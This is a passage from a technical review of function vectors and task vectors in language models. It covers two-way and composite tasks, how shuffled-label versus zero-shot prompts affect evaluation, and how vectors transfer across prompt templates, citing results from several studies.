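This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector, $y_v$. The full set of examples does not have this restriction, because summing several different pairs can give a matrix of higher rank.

Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Let "a" be $(1,0)^\top$ and "A" be $(0,1)^\top$. From two separate examples, one for each direction, the model gets

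$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two letters, as it should. If we first blend the examples with equal weights, the input part is $(1,1)^\top$ and so is the output part. The matrix is then

$$W_v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

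For both "a" and "A", the output is $(1,1)^\top$, an equal mixture of the two, so the blend preserves the letter but not the direction.

Other weights don't solve the problem exactly. Any rank-one matrix has the form $uw^\top$, so all its outputs are multiples of $u$. If it maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, then both are multiples of $u$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and has to return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. One blended example can therefore represent a two-way mapping exactly only if the mapping is copying ($y = x$) or negation ($y = -x$).

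We shouldn't apply this limit literally to a language model. If every output is a multiple of one vector, at most two tokens can rank first, one for positive multiples and one for negative. A vector for capital cities could then produce only two capitals, but real ones produce many. The later layers of a language model contain knowledge that the simplified model lacks. The derivation is best read as a prediction that two-way tasks will be unusually hard for task vectors. Dong and colleagues then tested this prediction.

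One test in Llama-7B created two-way tasks by mixing each task with its reverse in the same prompt. For instance, some examples went from English to French and others from French to English. Each input still had one right answer. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, then accuracy with the task vector, then the vector's accuracy on the two-way task as a share of few-shot accuracy.

| Task | One-way, examples | One-way, vector | Two-way, examples | Two-way, vector | Two-way share |
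|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 51% |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 67% |
| English and French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Present and past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 63% |

The letter-case result is the clearest, because the model was perfect with examples in both versions, while the vector's accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. Dong and colleagues report that the vector usually produced the right letter but in an unpredictable case, as in the calculation above. The French result is harder to interpret, because the model's own accuracy fell by 29 points when the directions were mixed.

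Two tasks were exceptions, as the theory allows. The vector got 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, close to the 100% and 83% with examples. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as a case of negation. A simpler explanation is that ordinary antonym lists already go in both directions, so "give the opposite" is one rule and mixing the directions adds nothing new.

It is more doubtful that a vector is worth exactly one example. In Llama-13B, the vector alone reached 85% on grammar and word-relation tasks, while one real example reached 56% and three reached 84%. On factual knowledge, the vector reached 69% and one example reached 70%. A blend of ten examples might well be better than a typical single one, so these figures don't refute the conjecture, but they do make "single example" a loose description.

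Dong and colleagues also tried placing a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that already had examples. On two-way tasks with four examples, this gave 72.5%, slightly more than the 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only. With no vector, the result was 67.2%.

### Lists that need two operations

Todd and colleagues had already tested some composite tasks in 2023, in which the model picks the last item in a list and then transforms it. In Last-Country-Capital, for example, "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" should give "Paris". These tests include every query, whether or not the model answers it correctly when given examples.

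They also asked whether a vector for such a task could come from vectors for simpler ones. Suppose a function vector is roughly a part for position plus a part for the operation. We can then take the vector for copying the last item, add the vector for giving the capital of the first, and subtract the vector for copying the first:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} \approx v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

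The "first" and "copy" parts cancel, leaving "last" and "capital". Building this summed vector requires no examples of the combined task. The table compares it with a vector extracted from such examples.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J, examples | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, summed | Llama 2 70B, examples | Llama 2 70B, extracted | Llama 2 70B, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
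| Capitalize | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Maker of a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

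Averaged over the eight tasks, the extracted vector reaches 31% accuracy in GPT-J and 62% in Llama 2 70B, which is 52% and 77% of few-shot accuracy. The models differ most on past tense, where GPT-J gets 89% with examples and 18% with the vector, while Llama 2 70B gets 98% and 93%. The Llama 2 70B result rules out the general claim that function vectors can't handle this combination, which testing only GPT-J might have suggested.

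The gap for French remains in the larger model, which gets 84% with examples and 13% with the vector. Todd and colleagues also report low accuracy for the plain French translation vector in that model, so the difficulty may come from translation itself rather than from composition.

We can check this in GPT-J for the six operations that Todd and colleagues also tested as plain zero-shot tasks. The query filter makes accuracy on the plain tasks comparable to the share of few-shot accuracy on lists.

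| Operation | Plain task, accuracy with vector | Last item of a list, share of few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalize | 71% | 70% |
| Past tense | 20% | 20% |
| English to French | 45% | 36% |
| Plural | 47% | 31% |
| Capital city | 83% | 47% |
| Antonym | 48% | 8% |

The extra step makes almost no difference for capitalization and past tense, but it matters a great deal for antonyms and capital cities. GPT-J's past-tense vector already performed poorly before it was combined with a list. An average over composite tasks mixes cases where the extra step matters with cases where it hardly does, and only testing each part on its own can separate them.

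The summed vector scores higher than the extracted one in 17 of 24 comparisons across GPT-J and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the same in three and lower in four, although several of its leads are within three points. Its clearest losses are in Llama 2 13B, where it scores 37% on capital cities, compared with 73% for the extracted vector, and 12% on French, compared with 32%.

The most surprising result is for capital cities in GPT-J, where the summed vector gets 60%, the extracted vector 15% and real examples 32%. GPT-J can evidently name the capital of the last country far more often than it does after ten examples. Few-shot accuracy can therefore understate what a model can do, because the examples may fail to bring out an ability it has.

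Vector addition also works in some models that take images as well as text. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, extracted vectors for single attributes of objects, such as color or material, and added them to get vectors for two-attribute tasks. Across ten such pairs in IDEFICS-8B, average accuracy was 66.5% with the summed vectors, 68.5% with vectors extracted from the combined task, and 38.6% with sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors. With three attributes, the summed vector beat the extracted one on three of four tasks. Results were weaker in two other models. The tasks in this study also combine attributes side by side, which may be easier than applying one operation to the result of another.

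### Broad changes in behavior

Some tasks specify only a quality that the answer should have, not a definite mapping from input to output. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which use the main difference between activations on paired texts, one with the desired quality and one without. Function vectors were better on all four precise tasks: antonyms, synonyms, capitalization and capital cities. On capitalization in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 29% without a vector, 97% with the function vector and 67% with the best in-context vector.

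Function vectors reduced performance on the two behavioral tasks. When asked to make toxic sentences harmless, Llama 2 7B gave safe answers 67% of the time without a vector but only 41% with the function vector, and results varied greatly between runs. When asked to turn negative reviews positive, the chat model's success rate fell from 24% to 15% with the function vector. In-context vectors reached 96% and 87% on the two tasks, respectively.

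Those last two figures are less impressive than they look, because the in-context vectors behind them also made the text much more repetitive, and a classifier can count meaningless fragments as safe. Brumley and colleagues also tuned the strength and number of examples for in-context vectors but not for function vectors. Still, none of this explains why the function vectors did worse than no vector at all.

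Brumley and colleagues suggest that a few attention heads can't produce such behaviors. In their tests, function vectors worked well on tasks where the top 20 heads had a large total effect, such as capital cities, and badly where it was small, such as detoxification. But a head's effect is measured by the probability of one right answer. There are many ways to rewrite an insult politely, and a head could make all of them more likely without changing the probability of the reference answer much. Small effects could therefore mean either that the heads don't matter or that the method can't find the ones that do.

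The standard layer was also a poor choice for these tasks. When Brumley and colleagues moved the vector to the middle of the model, average behavioral performance rose by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised performance by up to 21%. The vectors contained some useful information that the original test did not reveal. Because the study compares the vectors with an unsteered model, it doesn't show how well Llama 2 would do these tasks when given examples.

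### Failures of the model and failures of the vector

A poor vector often indicates that the model itself handles the task poorly. Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the quality of a model's internal encoding of a task predicts how well it performs the task from examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that models can do worse on composite tasks when they fail to identify how the steps fit together, and that matching the examples to the steps can help.

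The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate, as tests on negation show. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, finding the negation word in a sentence and finding its scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". They included only sentences that the model got right when given ten examples.

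Vectors gave up to 90% accuracy at identifying the negation word in GPT-J and up to 80% in Qwen3-4B. This task has only three possible answers, "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that merely promoted those words could do well. Accuracy at identifying the scope of the negation ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, vector type and answer format. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on this second task.

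Long answers can't be the only reason for the poor results on scope, because vectors also did badly in a format that asks only for the last word of the scope. But in this format, GPT-J got only 24.5% right with examples, while a simple heuristic gets 57%. GPT-J may never have learned the rule from the examples, and some of the roughly 264 test sentences it got right, out of 1,078, may have been lucky guesses. In that case there would be no vector for scope to extract, and keeping only the correct answers wouldn't help.

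Qwen3-4B gives a fairer test because it had learned something about scope. With examples, it got 76% right when it had to write out the scope and 70% when it had to bracket it, compared with 56% for a heuristic. Vectors still recovered at most half of its correct answers, so the failure is at least partly due to the vectors.

Sometimes the problem is the prompts that the vector comes from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each new state. The same moves in a different order can lead to a different state. They wanted to make the model continue as if one part of its current state had been different.

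Shih and colleagues report that vectors from example prompts "transferred poorly" to this task, but they give no figure. They then averaged attention-head outputs recorded while the model wrote its own lists of states, and built new vectors from five selected heads. These produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out items, compared with 80% for a more targeted edit of the model's activations and about 2% for random edits of the same kind. So a vector could steer the model on this task, but example prompts were a poor source for it.

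The new vectors differ from ordinary function vectors because they change one value within a task that the model is already doing, and Shih and colleagues add them at eight times their original size. Their success therefore doesn't show that function vectors generalize to state tracking, but it does show that one vector's failure is weak evidence that no vector would work. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* also supports this last point by showing that directly trained vectors are more accurate than those extracted from a model's activations.

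## Choosing the prompt that receives the vector

A vector's accuracy depends on the prompt that receives it as well as the prompts it came from. Researchers usually test vectors in a zero-shot prompt or a shuffled-label prompt. Without a vector, models tend to fail on most queries in both. But a shuffled-label prompt can still contain a lot of information about the task, and a vector that works well there may be almost useless in a zero-shot prompt.

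### What each prompt still tells the model

Suppose the task is to name a country's capital. A prompt with real examples might be "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →", and the right answer is "Lima". This is simpler than the format Todd and colleagues use, which has ten examples and puts Q before each input and A before each answer.

| | Zero-shot prompt | Shuffled-label prompt |
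|---|---|---|
| Text | Peru → | France → Cairo, Japan → Paris, Egypt → Tokyo, Peru → |
| Format | Something follows the arrow | One name follows each arrow |
| Type of answer | Not shown | Capital cities |
| Candidate answers | Not shown | A few capitals, but not Lima |
| Mapping | Not shown | Not shown, but easy to guess |

If a prompt pairs countries with the wrong capitals and ends with "Peru →", a model will probably still infer that it should give Peru's capital. Antonyms are harder to infer from mismatched pairs. In "big → late, early → small, hot →", both sides are common adjectives, so the task could just as well be synonyms.

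Shuffled examples also reveal more about the possible answers in some tasks than in others. In a sentiment task, they show "positive" and "negative", which are the only possible answers. In a capitals task, they show what kind of word to give but not the correct one.

Zero-shot prompts also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues, who test their vectors only in zero-shot prompts, follow the query with just a tab character, an even weaker cue than the letter A that an answer should come next.

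### The same vectors in both prompts

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors in both kinds of prompt on their six featured tasks. In GPT-J they also tested the layer average, the mean hidden state at one layer over many example prompts. The table also shows the headroom recovered. The ceiling is 100% because of the filter on queries.

| Model and vector | Shuffled-label accuracy | Headroom recovered | Zero-shot accuracy | Headroom recovered |
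|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | – | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-J, layer average | 79.5% | 66% | 9.5% | 4% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 85% | 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), no vector | 32.5% | – | 6.7% | – |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 90.7% | 86% | 57.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, no vector | 52.3% | – | 8.2% | – |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 93% | 83.8% | 82% |

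For the function vector in GPT-J, the calculation is

$$\text{shuffled: } \frac{90.8-39.1}{100-39.1} = \frac{51.7}{60.9} \approx 85\% \qquad \text{zero-shot: } \frac{57.5-5.5}{100-5.5} = \frac{52.0}{94.5} \approx 55\%$$

For the layer average, it is 40.4/60.9, or 66%, in shuffled prompts and 4.0/94.5, or 4%, in zero-shot ones.

In GPT-J, the function vector adds almost the same number of points in both prompts, 51.7 and 52.0, but it brings accuracy much closer to the ceiling in the shuffled prompt, where accuracy started higher. Comparing only points gained would hide this difference. It would also make Llama 2 70B look like the worst of the three models in shuffled prompts, with a gain of 44.2, although it has the highest accuracy with the vector. It gained the least because its accuracy without the vector was already the highest.

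The results for the layer average depend even more on the prompt. In shuffled prompts, it is only 11 points behind the function vector, so an evaluator who ran only that test might conclude that selecting heads is hardly worth the effort. In zero-shot prompts, it is 48 points behind and barely better than adding no vector, perhaps because it contains so much information besides the task.

### Why the two tests can rank methods differently

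The function vector beats the layer average in both tests, so here only the size of its lead changes. The order could also reverse. Suppose that a model needs to know both the type of answer and the mapping, and that a shuffled prompt always supplies the type but never the mapping. Vector X conveys the mapping on 80% of queries but the type of answer on only 10%. Vector Y conveys the mapping on 60% and the type on 90%. If these successes are independent, the accuracies are:

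| | Shuffled-label | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Vector X | 80% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Vector Y | 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |

X conveys the mapping better, while Y is better at replacing the examples altogether. Each test ranks X and Y correctly for one of these purposes.

Shuffled prompts can also be harder than zero-shot prompts in a way this calculation leaves out. Their examples are wrong, and if the model follows them, the vector has to counteract misleading evidence that a zero-shot prompt doesn't contain.

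### How much of the task survives shuffling

The best-known evidence that wrong examples still help predates function vectors. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in example prompts with random ones from the same set. They tested six language models, including GPT-J and GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Performance fell by only 0–5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

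They then replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, which lowered scores by 3–16 points in most of the setups they tried. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points when the models predicted the answer from the input in the usual way. On these tasks, the examples helped mainly by showing the kind of input, the set of possible answers and the format, and a shuffled-label prompt preserves all three.

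Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities that could explain this. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and then relying on what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs. With recognition alone, the model's answer depends on which inputs and answers appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired:

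$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Shuffling changes only the pairing, so a model that relied purely on recognition would do equally well on shuffled prompts.

To separate the two abilities, Pan and colleagues tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers. With abstract labels, the model has to learn the mapping from the examples. Accuracy with random labels was better than chance even in models with 350 million parameters, and it stayed roughly flat as models grew or got more examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both, and in the largest models with 32 examples it was well above accuracy with random labels. Random labels therefore hurt large models more, relative to correct labels, than the average in the 2022 study suggests.

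Neither study used tasks like those in most tests of function vectors, on which shuffling sharply lowers accuracy. In GPT-J, shuffling cut accuracy on the six featured tasks from 100% to 39.1%. The filter on queries exaggerates this drop because it sets the starting point at 100%, but Davidson and colleagues found a similar drop without that filter. Across their 50 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 82.1% with ten real examples and 19.9% with ten shuffled ones.

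One reason is probably that the studies score answers differently. Min and colleagues had the model choose the most probable option from a fixed list, so it could never give an answer of the wrong type, even without examples. Todd and colleagues require the right token to rank first in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Another reason is that the pairs can help a model recognize a familiar task. A model may already have learned antonyms, but the prompt needs a pair such as "big → small" to show that the answer should be one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

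We can estimate how much of the task a shuffled prompt leaves in place by calculating how much of the headroom the shuffled examples recover on their own, as if they were a vector. In GPT-J, they raise accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%, which is 36% of the headroom. They recover 28% in GPT-NeoX and 48% in Llama 2 70B.

The same calculation on the 50 tasks of Davidson and colleagues gives much lower figures:

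| Model | Zero-shot | Ten shuffled examples | Ten real examples | Headroom recovered by shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.8% | 13.0% | 65.6% | −10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.3% | 15.4% | 75.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 19.9% | 82.1% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 6.9% | 18.1% | 80.4% | 15% |

These include the lowest and highest of the 12 models in that study. On average over this suite, shuffled examples preserve little information about the task, and in the smallest model they hurt performance more than they help. The mix of tasks is a likely cause. In 27 of the 50 tasks, the right answer is a word in the query itself, such as the last item in a list. After shuffling, the answers shown usually come from other lists, so the examples wrongly suggest that the answer should come from outside the query. The large head start in GPT-J is therefore partly due to the choice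 of the six featured tasks.

### What later work adds about recognition and misleading examples

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. More recent work has looked for the parts of the model responsible for recognition and for learning.

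Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored attention heads to find recognition heads, which push the model towards the possible labels as a group, and learning heads, which push it towards the right label over the others. On seven classification datasets, disabling the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top learning heads cut accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still possible labels.

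Adding vectors built from recognition heads to zero-shot prompts brought classification accuracy back to roughly its level with real examples, while vectors from learning heads did less. The paper concludes that models do badly in zero-shot prompts mainly because they fail to recognize the task. The accuracy result follows partly from the definition of recognition heads, which are heads whose output points towards the labels. It also depends on the task, since vectors from learning heads worked better when the model had to write a positive or negative film review.

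Wrong examples can steer a model toward wrong answers as well as withhold information. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight descriptions of cats and dogs with nonsense labels drawn from five words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the right answer, "dog". When all eight examples had the same real but wrong label, accuracy was at most 12% in six models, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced.

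Liu concludes that models treat the answers they see as a complete list of allowed answers. That seems right for tasks with a few labels but too strong for capitals or antonyms. With the shuffled prompts of Todd and colleagues, GPT-J gave the right answer 39% of the time, even though it wasn't among the examples. For these tasks, the model seems to treat the answers as examples of the kind of answer expected.

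Consistently wrong examples can also be worse than none. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the labels, so that every positive review had a negative label and vice versa. Across eight classification datasets, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.3% with eight correct examples, 69.5% with none and 52.8% with eight swapped ones. Every prompt also included a written instruction, which explains the high score with no examples. A swapped-label prompt would be a severe test for a function vector because the vector would have to overcome examples that all support the opposite mapping, whereas a shuffled prompt has no consistent wrong rule.

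### Heads chosen in shuffled prompts

Todd and colleagues use shuffled ten-example prompts to rank the heads as well as to test the vector, and the tasks used for ranking include the six featured ones. A high score on the shuffled-label test is therefore partly circular, because the heads were chosen for helping in shuffled prompts.

This can't be the main reason the function vector beats the layer average, which involves no selection of heads. If it were, we would expect the function vector's lead to be largest in shuffled prompts. But its lead in headroom recovered is 19 points in shuffled prompts and 51 points in zero-shot prompts.

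Vectors seem to work better when they are tested in the kind of prompt used to select their heads. Davidson and colleagues tested vectors from examples and vectors from written instructions in both shuffled and zero-shot prompts. For the instruction vectors, they ranked heads in prompts with no examples and an irrelevant text in place of the instruction. Vectors from examples did better in shuffled prompts, while vectors from instructions did better in zero-shot prompts and showed a larger difference between the two. If shuffled prompts were easier in general, both kinds of vector would have done better in them.

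Davidson and colleagues attribute the advantage of example vectors in shuffled prompts partly to how they choose the heads. Their design can't isolate the effect of that choice, because the average activations in each vector also come from the matching kind of prompt. Ranking heads in one kind of prompt and testing in another would at least remove the overlap between selection and testing. Yin and Steinhardt do this in their experiments on disabling heads. They rank heads in shuffled prompts but measure the effect of disabling them in prompts with correct examples.

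### Matching the test to the claim

The zero-shot test is the right one for the claim that a vector can replace examples, and for anyone who wants to steer a model without writing any. Success is more impressive in this test, but failure is harder to interpret. When function vectors fail in zero-shot prompts, as *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports for Gemma 3, the vector might lack the mapping, or it might contain it but fail to convey what sort of answer to give. Adding the same vector to a shuffled prompt would help distinguish these cases. If accuracy rose well above the level without the vector, the vector must contain something about the mapping.

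The shuffled test is better for the narrower claim that a vector conveys how inputs relate to answers, provided that evaluators also report accuracy without the vector. GPT-J's 90.8% accuracy with the vector is much less informative if readers don't know that it scored 39.1% without it.

Classification tasks are hard to evaluate with either test. With only a few labels, shuffled examples may already bring the model close to its ceiling, as the results of Min and colleagues suggest, which leaves little for a vector to add. In a zero-shot prompt, a vector can raise accuracy a lot just by conveying the labels. On the seven datasets that Yang and colleagues used, guessing at random among the labels would give 40% accuracy. An improvement from near zero to 40% might therefore show no knowledge of the mapping, so random guessing among the labels is a fairer zero-shot baseline. Evaluators could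 also extract the vector from examples with abstract labels, as in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of what the labels mean.

Nadaf also found that tasks with higher zero-shot accuracy without the vector had higher accuracy with it in all six models tested, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.87. Nadaf takes this to mean that vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than add new ones. That fits the idea of task recognition, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy with the vector is accuracy without it plus the gain, so the two would tend to correlate even if the gain were unrelated to the starting accuracy.

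Another option is a prompt with a few correct examples, which is suitable for testing whether a vector improves on ordinary prompting. Dong and colleagues tried this with task vectors.

| Correct examples in the prompt | Factual knowledge, without vector | Factual knowledge, with vector | Algorithmic tasks, without vector | Algorithmic tasks, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 63.3% | 14.1% | 84.7% |
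| 1 | 61.8% | 76.4% | 72.8% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 80.3% | 82.1% | 87.0% |

On algorithmic tasks, the gain falls from 71 points to 11 and then to 5, while accuracy with the vector hardly changes. The gain shrinks almost entirely because accuracy without the vector rises, so a small gain in an informative prompt doesn't mean the vector has stopped working.

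## Changing the wording and format of the task

To get the opposite of "hot" without giving examples, a researcher could use the prompt "hot →", "The opposite of hot is", or a multiple-choice question with "cold" among the options. If the antonym vector represents only the task, it should work in all of these prompts. But it may also encode the layout of the example prompts and the form of their answers, which may not suit a new prompt.

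Studies seem to disagree about whether function vectors depend on the wording and format of the task. Nadaf concludes that they don't depend on the style of the template, while Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, report that vectors for the same task are almost unrelated when they come from different formats. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each study changed.

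### New delimiters and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues first tested a small change, writing 20 new templates that differ from the original in the text that introduces and separates inputs and answers. They then added GPT-J's existing vectors to prompts in these templates. The table gives averages over the six featured tasks, with headroom measured from a ceiling of 100%.

| Template | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Headroom recovered | Shuffled, no vector | Shuffled, with vector | Headroom recovered |
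|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% | 39.1% | 90.8% | 85% |
| 20 others | 6.2% | 40.0% | 36% | 32.3% | 76.2% | 65% |

Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar to those with the original template, which is a bit generous because the vectors recover about a third less of the headroom in zero-shot prompts. The new templates may explain some of this gap, since GPT-J might also do worse in them with real examples.

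The results also vary much more. The standard deviation in zero-shot prompts is 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the original template. If most of that spread is between templates, a template one standard deviation below the average would reach only about 23%.

Todd and colleagues also put the antonym vector into ordinary sentences, where x stands for the query:

| Sentence | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
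|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer text about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The same vector scores 48.2% in the original zero-shot prompt, but the test in ordinary sentences is easier. In that test, GPT-J generates five tokens and gets credit if the antonym appears anywhere among them, and the vector acts at every new token instead of only once. The higher score may therefore not mean that the vector works better in ordinary sentences.

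Even so, this is good evidence that the vector works outside lists of word pairs. None of the sentences prompts for an opposite, and the last one prompts for a synonym, so the antonyms must come from the vector. Todd and colleagues report that vectors for the other five featured tasks also did about as well in sentences as in zero-shot prompts.

With the French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". In another case, it gave the French word and then translated the sentence itself. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than word-by-word translation. Another explanation is that the vector, added again at every token, kept pushing the model towards French.

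### Eight templates for each task

Nadaf ran a much larger test on newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Each of the 12 tasks has eight templates, two in each of four styles. For antonyms, they include:

- **Natural:** "The opposite of {X} is"
- **Symbolic:** "antonym({X}) ="
- **Question:** "What is the antonym of {X}?"
- **Formal:** "Antonym relation: {X} maps to"

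Nadaf computes a vector for each template by averaging the difference between activations on 15 prompts with five examples and on the same 15 prompts without them. Nadaf then adds each vector to 50 zero-shot prompts in the template it came from and 50 in each of the other seven. This gives 56 pairs of different templates per task, which add up to the 4,032 pairs mentioned earlier.

Moving a vector to another template reduced performance only slightly on average. Among tasks where vectors reached more than 10% in their own templates, the mean loss was between 1.9 and 5.8 points, depending on the model.

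To see what this loss measures, suppose that accuracy depends on the quality of the source template $s$, the ease of the target template $t$, and a bonus $m$ when they are the same:

$$A(s,t) = a_s + b_t + m\,[s = t]$$

The bracket is 1 when the templates match and 0 otherwise. Each template serves as source and as target equally often, so $a_s$ and $b_t$ have the same averages in both kinds of test and cancel out. The loss is therefore $m$, the advantage of a familiar template. A small loss means the advantage is small, but it doesn't mean that vectors work well in every template.

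Accuracy varied widely between templates. In the base Llama model, the antonym vector reached 92% with "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" but only 10% with "{X} has the opposite meaning of". For putting a word in capitals, accuracy was 90% with "The uppercase version of {X} is" and 0% with "{X} in uppercase is". Each vector was tested on the same template it came from.

Nadaf argues that failed transfers come mostly from weak source vectors and not from incompatible templates. The evidence is a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 between a vector's accuracy in its own template and its accuracy in others. The correlation seems to pool all the tasks, though, so part of it may reflect that plurals are easy and synonyms are hard in every template.

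Function vectors did no better when the source and target templates had the same style than when the styles differed. In base Llama, average accuracy was 42.4% within a style and 43.8% across styles, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the six models.

### What the template already tells the model

Nadaf's templates all contain a word or phrase that points to the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the model can do some tasks fairly well without a vector. The table shows results for base Llama and omits three tasks on which vectors stayed below 10%. The ceiling for headroom is accuracy with five examples.

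| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector, own template | Vector, other templates | Headroom, own | Headroom, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 93% | 95% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 41% | 31% |
| Capital city | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 77% | 73% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 91% | 32% |
| Color of an object | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 71% | 73% |
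| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 85% | 64% |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 92% | 102% |
| Capitalize | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 43% | 35% |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 208% | 189% |

On most tasks, the vectors transfer well by either measure. English to Spanish is the main exception. Accuracy falls from 83% to 66%, only 10 points above the 56% the model gets without a vector, and the headroom recovered falls from 91% to 32%. Nadaf attributes the drop to a few templates that give weak vectors. However, a weak source lowers both averages in the formula above equally, so some of these vectors probably depend on their own template.

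The high accuracy without the vector limits what Nadaf's study can show, because the wording of the prompts already identifies the task, so the vector doesn't have to. In contrast, GPT-J scored 5.5% on the bare queries of Todd and colleagues, which don't reveal the task. The correlation discussed earlier, between accuracy without the vector and accuracy with it, is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

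On the capital-city task, Llama gets 84% right with five examples, so it can recall most capitals, but it gets only 8% right with templates such as "The capital of {X} is". The examples, and therefore the vector, may mainly convey that the name should come immediately, without a longer description of the city first.

Nadaf's extraction method makes this more likely. The prompts with and without examples both name the task, so subtracting one average from the other should remove much of what the name contributes. If what remains is largely a signal to answer at once with a single word, it should work in many templates. It might also work for other tasks, which a researcher could check by adding the capital-city vector to an antonym template.

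Nadaf's study is therefore good evidence that vectors transfer between different wordings of an explicit request, but it provides much less evidence about whether a vector can specify which task the model should do.

### Predictions that were too low

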